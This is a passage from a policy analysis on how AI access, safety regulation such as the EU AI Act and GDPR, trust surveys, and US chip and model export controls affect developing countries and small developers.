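The panel argues that developing countries lack the ability to train and keep skilled people and the capacity to govern AI, as well as hardware. Without these, a country with access to AI depends on systems it cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel also points out that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, so money alone does not solve the problem.

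The panel cites a UN trade agency's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. The number matches an earlier UN count, in *Governing AI for Humanity*, of countries that had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN. That count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it predates the Geneva Dialogue. The 118 countries have had little part in the smaller forums, but most governments have now taken part in at least one discussion.

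The panel does not rank the obstacles it describes, and it warns that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings and focuses on large firms and formal jobs. So although its account of what developing countries lack is broadly convincing, it gives little guidance on what to fix first.

### From electricity to institutions

Electricity is the first requirement, because a phone needs charging and a clinic cannot use a chatbot during a power cut. The World Bank lists unreliable electricity among the obstacles in South Asia and says Africa will need a more reliable supply to expand its use of AI. Building AI is more demanding, since a data centre needs a large, uninterrupted supply.

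Microsoft says AI depends on electricity, connectivity and computing, and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it. That is about twice the number of people who are offline. So even if the estimate includes everyone offline, nearly half of the people in it have some sort of internet connection but lack something else.

Lack of network coverage still keeps some people offline, but it is no longer the main reason. The ITU estimates that 97% of the world's people are covered by at least a 3G mobile network. That leaves roughly 250 million people without coverage, so at least 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline have a signal they are not using. A 3G connection is good enough for a text chatbot but slow for sending medical scans. Faster 5G networks cover only 4% of people in low-income countries, compared with 86% in high-income ones.

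Many people who are offline have a phone. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own one, but only 32% of the population uses the internet. The two figures cover different age groups, and some of these phones cannot go online, but the size of the gap still suggests that building more mobile masts would not be enough.

Price is probably one barrier. The ITU uses a widely recognised target that a basic mobile data plan should cost no more than 2% of average national income per person. The median price worldwide is 1.2%, but in the least developed countries it is 6.1%. In those countries, a person with half the average income would spend about 12% of it on a plan, before buying a phone. The World Bank says that cloud services have made powerful AI tools cheaper, so for this person the cost of getting online may matter more than the price of the AI.

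People who are connected still need skills to use AI. The World Bank lists gaps in adult literacy among the things holding back AI in South Asia, and a person who cannot read gets little from a text chatbot. Educated people need training too. The panel reports that around a third of teachers were using AI in 2024, and that the rest most often gave a lack of knowledge and skills as the reason they weren't.

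People can also use AI without benefiting from it. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than students without AI, but worse on a later test that they took without help. Students whose chatbot gave hints and guided them through each step did 127% better on the exercises and largely avoided the drop on the later test. A survey of AI use would count both groups as having access, although only one had a tool designed to help them learn.

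Language is a barrier even for people who are online and can read. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and optimise their models for a small fraction of them. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than others even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. Better language support seems to help. Microsoft gives improved performance in Asian languages as one reason AI use grew rapidly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan early in 2026. But these languages have tens of millions of speakers and a lot of text online. The panel cites recent studies in which the performance gap for less well-served languages is not narrowing.

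Poor language support can also make a system dangerous. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and described a patient's intravenous antibiotics to them as "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English.

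Language coverage is hard to measure well. The panel's world map is based on how many datasets and models developers have shared on the Hugging Face platform for each language, which doesn't show whether those resources work. Each country also gets the score of its best-served native language, so the map doesn't show how well speakers of its other languages are served. Still, the panel cites an encouraging estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations needed for AI systems to include them.

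The last barrier is a lack of local institutions able to buy a system, check it and act on its results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients were treated. In a district with no eye surgeon, the same software would mostly detect disease that could not be treated locally.

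Checking a system also requires local work. In one country's national health app, an AI assistant was right in 93% of first consultations, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. A health ministry without the staff to run such a comparison has to rely on what the sellers tell it. Even if there were no safety rules, it would need those staff to choose a good product.

### Which barrier comes first in Brazil?

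Brazil has better data on AI use than most developing countries, including official figures as well as Microsoft's estimates. In 2025, 32% of its internet users said they had used generative AI, according to Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026). It is very likely that most Brazilians who do not use AI already have an internet connection. This is true as long as more than about 60% of Brazilians use the internet. The world average is 76%, and Brazil is not a poor country by world standards.

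Most Brazilians who do not use AI already have electricity and basic connectivity, so something else is stopping them. Language is an unlikely explanation, because Portuguese is widely used online. Other possible explanations are a lack of skills, the cost of a better phone or data plan, and seeing no reason to use AI. The survey result doesn't show which matters most. Brazilian businesses face a similar problem. Only 17.5% used AI in 2025, though nearly all presumably have electricity.

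Comparison with Brazil's official survey also suggests that Microsoft's estimate may be too low. Microsoft estimated that 17.1% of working-age Brazilians used AI in the second half of 2025. That would match the survey only if about 53% of them were online, which is implausibly low. The survey should give a higher number because it covers a whole year and may include people who tried a chatbot once. But Microsoft may also be missing people who use AI only on their phones, in which case the gap between North and South could be smaller than Microsoft estimates.

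Across low-income countries, 68% of people are offline, so most people who do not use AI lack an internet connection. The World Bank says that whether countries can put AI tools to work is now a bigger problem than the technology itself. This describes Brazil well, but low-income countries need to get people online before AI training would help most of them.

### What this means for safety rules

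About two in three people in low-income countries are offline, whether because of coverage, price, skills or something else. Loosening a safety rule for chatbots would not give them direct access to AI. Kratsios's claim that a focus on safety isolates developing countries therefore poorly explains why most people there do not use AI. The extra trust that safety tests can earn would not bring these people online either.

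Safety rules can affect people who are offline, because others use AI on their behalf. The panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that gives clinical advice and translates to and from Kinyarwanda. Their patients can benefit without a phone, as long as the clinic is connected. If a badly designed rule kept the tool out of the clinic, those patients would lose that benefit, and if the ministry approved a tool that mistranslated their symptoms, they would bear the harm.

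Safety policy may matter more for building AI than for using it. Anyone seriously trying to build or adapt a model already has electricity, a connection and technical skills, so the cost of complying with a rule is more likely to decide whether they go ahead. How much it matters depends on what they want to build. A team that wants to train a frontier model in a country with no large computing cluster will run out of compute long before it has to pay for a safety test. (Export controls can make that shortage worse, although states impose them for national security reasons.)

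Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one. The panel says that developers in the Global South have used open-weight models to predict crop yields and to analyse medical images at the bedside. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the original developer cannot withdraw the model. If governments stopped companies from publishing the weights of their best models, these developers would lose access to models they could not train on their own hardware. The panel also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which would be a safety reason for such a restriction.

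Safety rules will probably matter more for access as more people get online. The ITU estimates that the number of internet users rose by about 200 million in the past year. These new users can in principle open a chatbot, so they are now directly affected by whether a company offers one in their country, in a language they speak and with safeguards that work.

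## Do safety rules slow innovation and adoption?

American officials said at the summits that safety rules burden developers and protect incumbents, while the EU argued that rules build the trust people need before they will use AI. Both could be right, since a compulsory test might put one start-up out of business and make a hospital willing to buy from another. The important questions are how large each effect is and who feels it.

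### Fixed costs and small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it does not depend on how much a company sells. A lawyer who explains a new law charges about the same whether the product has a hundred customers or a million. If complying costs €200,000 a year, a firm with €1 million in sales spends 20% of its revenue on it, which may be more than its entire profit, while a firm with €100 million in sales spends 0.2%.

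Complying with the EU's AI Act may cost less than this for a single product. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, which he attributes to the European Commission. Compliance for one such system would cost the smaller firm 2.4% to 4% of a year's revenue, and for five it would cost 12% to 20%. Nobody can check the estimate against actual costs yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

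Developers also lose time and abandon projects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 650 German app developers about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. When asked about the challenges of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app from the market, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had closed down by October 2019, so it may understate the harm. But developers who dislike a law may blame it for products that would have failed anyway.

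### What happened to apps after GDPR

Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

The disappearances probably hurt few users, since the apps that left had only about 3% of total usage. The missing new apps matter more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. If they could, a costly law would mostly deter apps that few people wanted. The researchers tested this by comparing the fall in the number of new apps with the fall in their use. Relative to the size of the market, use of new apps fell by 45%, almost as much as their number. This suggests that the law deterred future successes about as often as future failures. The researchers estimated that GDPR would reduce the benefit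 consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

These estimates assume that GDPR caused the changes, and the study has no proper control group. In the year after GDPR, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six distant markets, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and colleagues point out that GDPR affects developers worldwide, because it covers anyone who processes EU residents' data. But the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

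A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes the fall in the number of apps in Google's store to Google's own policy. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would soon have to meet a newer technical standard, and it then removed those that did not. More than 600,000 apps had gone by the end of April 2018, before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store fell much less. Some of the evidence from Janßen and colleagues also fits this explanation. They found that the apps that disappeared had received few recent updates and inferred that developers did not want to pay for compliance, but Google would also have removed such apps for being out of date.

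The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because it was about as large in Apple's store. It began before GDPR took effect, so a maturing app market could have contributed, but developers may also have been anticipating the law. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that GDPR reduced the number of new apps and weak evidence that it drove out old ones.

The effect on new apps could carry over to AI, where many developers are small and success is just as hard to predict. But GDPR hurt developers by limiting what they could do with personal data, which a safety test would not do. Of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. GDPR also applies to almost every app that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's heaviest duties cover a limited set of uses.

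### French firms just below 50 employees

French labour law offers a cleaner test, because a firm's duties increase sharply when it reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) compared patenting by firms on either side of this threshold.

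The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the economists also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They seem to have passed up growth that would have brought them under the rules.

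In the economists' model of the whole economy, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by about 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only incremental innovation fell; firms with radical ideas still pursued them, presumably because a big success would more than pay for the extra duties.

The French evidence is strong for rules that start at a certain company size, but only indirect for AI safety. A French firm can avoid the labour rules by staying small, whereas a ten-person company that sells recruitment software in the EU must comply with the AI Act. The finding about radical innovation is relevant to frontier models because it suggests that moderate compliance costs are unlikely to stop a company from pursuing a major advance. They are more likely to stop a small firm from adding a useful feature to an existing product.

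### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on high-risk ones such as credit scoring, requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package, in November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026. The dates in the table come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

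| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | Bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a summary of training content |
| **2 August 2026** | Commission can fine those developers; companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI and disclose deepfakes |
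| **2 December 2026** | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| **2 August 2027** | Deadline for countries to set up regulatory sandboxes |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing |
| **2 August 2028** | Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

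The duties for high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president, said the delay would allow time to finish the standards and guidelines that companies need, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She denied that the EU was backing down. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich says the original deadline was practically impossible to meet. Companies can't plan tests without written criteria for passing them, and paying lawyers to guess at those criteria doesn't make AI systems safer.

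The new dates are fixed, so the same problem could return if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. The delay does not ease those requirements, although the Omnibus also reduced some paperwork.

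The timetable also favours products that are already on sale. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that reaches the market before its deadline falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards (systems for public authorities are treated differently). A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid costs that a competitor launching a month later must pay. The first company would also have a reason to delay major improvements, including ones that would make the software safer.

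### Has the AI Act slowed innovation?

The EU AI Act's most expensive duties have never applied, so any effect they have had so far must come from companies preparing for them or avoiding them in advance. This makes it hard to test claims that the Act has already damaged European innovation or that it has done no harm.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses patent applications to study the effects of GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a package of environmental policies. EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms in any of the three fields. Applications for core AI techniques grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the rules did not suppress innovation and, combined with public investment, encouraged it. This fits the Porter hypothesis, an economic theory that well-designed rules can push firms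 to find better methods that offset some or all of the cost of complying.

However, the AI figures are a poor test of the Act. They compare 2016–2020 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law, and patents filed in 2021 mostly reflect earlier research. The EU also supported AI and chips with large public programmes, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the rules.

The results for GDPR are more informative, because no comparable subsidies came with it. European patents in privacy technology grew by 23%, compared with 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which tend to be of higher quality, European patents grew by 71% and American ones by 44%. But these patents cover computer security and encryption, which a privacy law makes more valuable. The figures do not include new games or fitness apps that developers gave up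 on, so GDPR could easily have reduced the number of new apps while encouraging better encryption.

Tomić and Dragičević also examined why Europe spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States. They attribute about 2% of the gap to regulation, far less than to fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries or public research funding. They measure regulation with a general index of product market rules, which is too broad to isolate the effect of AI law. Their estimate is still useful evidence against the idea that regulation explains most of Europe's lag.

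### Which law delayed which product?

Critics of the AI Act often point to AI products that reached Europe late. The best-known cases date from 2024, before any part of the Act applied. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Elon Musk blamed GDPR for limits on how his company X could use European data to train AI. Meta and Apple also complained about EU rules when they held back AI models and features. Apple mainly objected to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open some functions to rivals. The companies may also have been worried about the AI Act's future requirements.

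It is easier to tell which law delayed a product when the company names the duty it cannot meet. The obstacle is privacy law if the company lacks permission to train on users' posts, and competition law if it would have to let a competitor's device use the same feature. Since August 2025, a company could also delay a general-purpose model because it has not finished the documents that the AI Act requires. Companies have an interest in blaming the law they most want to change, so their explanations are more convincing when the product appears soon after regulators settle the issue.

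In a survey of small technology companies reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, one-third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, largely because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% said they had not. The answers don't separate privacy from safety. They also don't show what users lost, because some of the features may have handled people's data carelessly, in which case removing them was the purpose of the rule.

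### How thresholds and sandboxes change the burden

The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt them, but an exemption gives firms just below the threshold a reason not to grow. Suppose a law costs €200,000 a year and applies only to firms with revenue of at least €10 million. A firm that earns €9.9 million and keeps 10% as profit makes €990,000. If its revenue grows to €10.1 million, its profit falls to €810,000 because it now has to comply. It would need revenue of about €11.9 million to make €990,000 again. Aghion and colleagues found this kind of incentive in France. Lawmakers can reduce it by adding duties gradually as a firm grows.

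The EU has reduced small firms' paperwork while keeping their main duties. Mondaq lists simpler technical documents, proportionate assessments, lighter quality management and lower fines. The Omnibus extended this relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A firm that outgrows these limits faces more paperwork, but the increase is smaller than if it had been fully exempt, and €200,000 is a minor expense for a company of that size.

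Exempting small companies from a safety rule is safe only to the extent that small companies' systems are less dangerous. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, so a law that covers only large frontier developers, as California's does, misses few of the models it is meant to cover. Company size is a bad guide to the danger of a medical or recruitment tool, because a firm with five employees can sell a faulty diagnostic system to hundreds of clinics. The EU's approach makes more sense for these tools.

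Legal relief may also help small firms less than lawmakers expect. Mills points out that companies using a high-risk system cannot pass all the compliance risk to the supplier. A cautious bank may therefore ask a start-up for the same documents it would ask of a large supplier. The start-up might benefit from a recognised test, because it has no well-known brand to reassure the bank.

Regulatory sandboxes reduce uncertainty about the law more than they reduce the cost of complying with it. A company that tests its system under a regulator's supervision can learn what the law requires before spending much on the wrong design. This would have helped the German developers who said they did not understand GDPR's details, but it would have done less for those who complained about administrative work, since a company still has to comply after it leaves the sandbox.

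The EU's deadline for national sandboxes falls only four months before the duties for high-risk uses begin, so a developer who waits for a sandbox to open may have too little time to redesign a product. Places are also likely to be limited, because each participant needs attention from officials who understand AI. A sandbox shared with neighbours, like the network Chile's science minister proposed in Geneva, is probably more realistic for a country with few such officials than one of its own.

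### Do rules build trust, and does trust increase use?

The European Commission's *AI Act* page states that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The law can increase adoption through trust only if it makes people trust AI more and they use it more as a result.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from surveys. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 48,340 people in 47 countries. People were more likely to trust AI if they thought current rules and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use it. In the researchers' statistical model, these views, combined into one factor, predicted trust more strongly than the benefits people expected, their concern about risks or their knowledge of AI. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had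 assurances such as human oversight and independent checks.

The researchers say that these are associations and do not establish causes. Someone who trusts institutions in general will probably think well of both the rules and the technology. Most respondents were also unaware of any laws or policies that applied to AI, so their answers reflect a general impression of regulation more than experience of it. Telling an interviewer that an independent check would be reassuring is also weaker evidence than paying more for a product that has passed one, because it commits the respondent to nothing.

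The second step looks weaker. The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Between the two surveys, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of these countries. In Brazil, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that attitudes had changed little since 2023, with almost as many people excited about AI as nervous about it.

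The EU's statement that there is "no adoption without trust" is therefore too strong. Many people use AI that they do not fully trust. The likely reason, according to the researchers, is that people have more faith in AI's ability to produce useful output than in its safety. Use might have grown faster if trust had grown too. But a hospital choosing software to read scans has far more to lose than someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, who takes little risk and can check the result, so surveys about AI in general are poor evidence about the hospital's decision.

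### Why do emerging economies report more trust?

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same survey, reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and that 80% use AI at least every few months, compared with 58%. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI, and Europe and North America as more sceptical.

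Higher trust in AI and greater use of it in emerging economies are awkward for the EU, because few of those countries have AI laws as extensive as its own. Opponents of regulation might conclude that rules make people suspicious. Supporters might reply that people in emerging economies are also more likely to consider their rules adequate, so confidence in the rules is associated with trust. China, which has many rules on AI, is among the countries with high trust and high use.

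Some of the difference in use probably comes from how the researchers recruited respondents. They used online panels, and half of respondents had been to university. In Brazil, 82% of respondents said they used AI regularly, but in the country's official survey only 32% of internet users had used generative AI. The Melbourne survey asked about a wider range of AI tools, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In India, 92% of respondents said they used AI regularly. Yet Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), based on a survey conducted a few months later, reports that only 14% of Indian adults said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States.

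Microsoft's estimates show the opposite pattern, with a higher rate of use in the global North than in the South. Gillespie and colleagues adjusted their comparison for age and education, but no adjustment can add the opinions of people who were not online to take the survey. The survey is therefore better evidence about connected, educated people in emerging economies than about whole populations.

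The difference in trust may be more real, but it has several possible causes. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies. People who expect AI to bring them a better job have a reason to welcome it however it is regulated. Public worry about AI may also lead to regulation, because it puts governments under more pressure to act.

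The Melbourne researchers finished collecting data in mid-January 2025, before the first parts of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February. The low trust they found among Europeans therefore cannot be a reaction to the Act in operation, and it is not evidence that the Act has failed to build trust.

An experiment would be more informative than another survey. A health service could offer clinics the same AI tool, show its independent safety certificate to a random selection of them, and compare adoption rates between the two groups. The EU's staggered deadlines also allow a comparison, since the high-risk rules will apply to recruitment software eight months before they apply to medical devices. But those two markets differ in many other ways, so the clinic experiment would be easier to interpret.

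### Which claim is better supported, and for whom?

The claim that rules burden developers is better supported, at least for small firms. It is hard to dispute that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them, and the French study shows convincingly how firms respond to costs that begin at a threshold. The GDPR study gives a plausible estimate of the effect on new products, though the size of that effect is uncertain. None of this evidence comes from AI safety rules in operation, and it supports the American argument about incumbents more than any general claim that safety holds back innovation.

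For frontier companies, delay matters far more than fees, because a few hundred thousand euros is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. A 60-day review could make such a company lose its lead over a rival, or delay a useful model for everyone. The app and labour studies cannot show how large those losses would be.

The claim that safety rules encourage adoption by building trust is most plausible for hospitals, banks and public bodies, which buy systems they cannot easily check and must answer for the results. It is much less convincing for people who already use free chatbots despite their doubts. Even for institutions, the benefit depends on whether the rules require tests of something that matters to the buyer. For example, a certificate based on tests in English is of little use to a clinic whose patients speak Kinyarwanda.

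For developers in poorer countries, the burden of safety rules may depend less on how strict the rules are than on how many different sets they must meet. If ten small countries each require their own €200,000 test, a firm that wants to sell in all of them must spend €2 million before it earns anything. A local start-up will probably sell only in its own country, and a large foreign company may skip the smallest markets. If the ten countries accepted one another's results, the firm would pay for the main test once and then only for extra checks in local languages. That would help the entrepreneurs whom Rwanda's minister described in Geneva without removing any safety requirements.

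## Do restrictions on chips and models shut countries out?

A start-up in Kigali with enough money could pass every safety test its neighbours set, but it can do nothing about a rule based on its location or its engineers' nationality. The United States has had such rules for advanced chips since 2022, and it restricted two AI models in the same way for less than three weeks in June 2026. AI companies have also limited access to some of their most capable models to selected organisations.

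Governments and companies often justify these restrictions as safety measures. A simple test of that claim is whether an equally careful user in another country would get the same access. If not, the restriction is at least partly about national security or commercial advantage.

### The chip caps that never took effect

The US Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Poland, were in a middle tier with a cap on each country's chip imports.

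The department set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, has a TPP of about 16,000. Each middle-tier country could import chips totaling 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Buyers and governments had several ways round the cap. An order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards it. A company that secured its data centres well enough could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 chips, and a government that reached an agreement with the United States could double its national cap.

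The caps would have mattered most to countries with big plans and the money to carry them out. Malawi would not have come close to its cap, but India's national AI programme alone would have passed the 50,000 cap with the chips it had or expected in February 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of those chips may be less powerful than an H100 and some suppliers would have been exempt. Still, India would probably have needed an agreement with Washington or special status for its companies.

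The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, cited national security and foreign policy in its official summary of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also aimed to give the best American models and large clusters of chips to countries and organisations that accepted certain safety and security measures. An Indian company could therefore earn a larger allowance by protecting its chips from theft, but a British company started with almost unlimited access, so equally careful users were treated differently.

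On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". American companies and partner governments had also protested.

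This timing weakens Michael Kratsios's claim that the framework shut out partners such as India, because no exporter ever had to obey the caps. The caps may have unsettled investors planning large data centres, but only for four months.

The rule formally remained in force for another year and a half. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement that the rule would not be enforced was itself a rule that officials should have submitted to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected the finding to have little practical effect, because the auditors cannot make BIS enforce anything. But a company planning a data centre in a middle-tier country could not be certain which rules would apply when its chips were ready to ship.

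### The chip rules now in force

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed the diffusion rule and dropped the national caps, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Instead, it requires licences for particular destinations and for data centres that serve certain customers. The table shows how the treatment of different countries has changed.

| Destination | Diffusion rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
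|---|---|---|
| **Close partners such as Britain and Japan** | Few limits | No licence for the destination |
| **India** | Cap of about 50,000 chips | No licence for the destination |
| **Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand** | Cap of about 50,000 chips each | Licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States |
| **United Arab Emirates** | Cap of about 50,000 chips | Licence, unless Washington has approved everyone involved in advance |
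| **China and other arms-embargoed countries** | Almost no access | Licence for chips, and for large amounts of computing power rented abroad |

The change has benefited India but not Indonesia. An Indonesian buyer could have ordered 1,700 chips without a licence under the old rule but now needs one for any covered chip.

BIS chose the five countries in the third row because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Diversion means chips sold to one buyer end up with another, in this case probably in China. BIS can add more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

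The other main change deals with renting chips. Until now, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about the capacity of 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

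The embargoed countries include some of the world's poorest. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti as embargoed. Most of these countries lack the money and electricity to build a large data centre anyway. But even if a university in Kinshasa found a donor for a single advanced server, its supplier would still need the US government's permission.

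### Who loses from the November rule?

The rule has little effect on people who only want to use AI, since they do not import chips. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that data centres with Chinese-owned customers would be affected most. He also expected problems for anyone who wants to own chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Organisations that rent from an American cloud provider would be less affected.

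This favours American companies. An American-owned data centre in Jakarta can receive chips if the supplier reports the shipment, while an Indonesian-owned one next door needs a licence. The difference has a security rationale, since US officials can more easily inspect and punish an American company. But the difference is awkward for an administration that had urged other countries to own their AI infrastructure. In New Delhi, Kratsios had said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours."

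BIS can still grant licences, and it is too early to know how often it will refuse. In the short term, delay and uncertainty may do more damage than refusals. Hendrichs expects new projects with Chinese links to wait for months, and says lenders will hold back if a developer cannot tell them when the chips will arrive. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, the Indonesian researcher M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan says investors who once had to follow only Indonesian rules must now follow American ones too.

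The affected governments have mostly tried to show that they can be trusted. Indonesia said it was reviewing the measure and was open to technical talks. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said most chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. In 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were for use there.

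These figures support both sides. Washington's worry is reasonable, because a trading hub that handles so many chips on paper is an obvious place to hide where they really go. But the chips that Singapore's own companies use are a small part of the problem, and Singapore's government says it already knows where those chips are. Inspections could let these companies keep their access without weakening the controls.

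Johnson connects the new rule to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and designing biological weapons. Limiting a reckless developer's computing power could well make people safer, but a licence depends mainly on where a customer's parent company is based. The rule would restrict a Chinese firm training a model to detect cancer, but not a careless developer in Britain. The main exception based on use is for systems that recommend products to shoppers or content to social media users.

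American policy towards China is also partly commercial. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the administration began in January 2026 to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Paying the US government does not make the chips less dangerous. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the November rule, which restricts Malaysian buyers because their chips might end up in China.

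### How Washington withdrew two AI models

Chip controls work slowly because a data centre keeps the chips it already has. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off users in minutes. Until June 2026, being cut off was mostly a theoretical worry for foreign customers of American AI companies.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix software weaknesses.

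Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model for national security reasons. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

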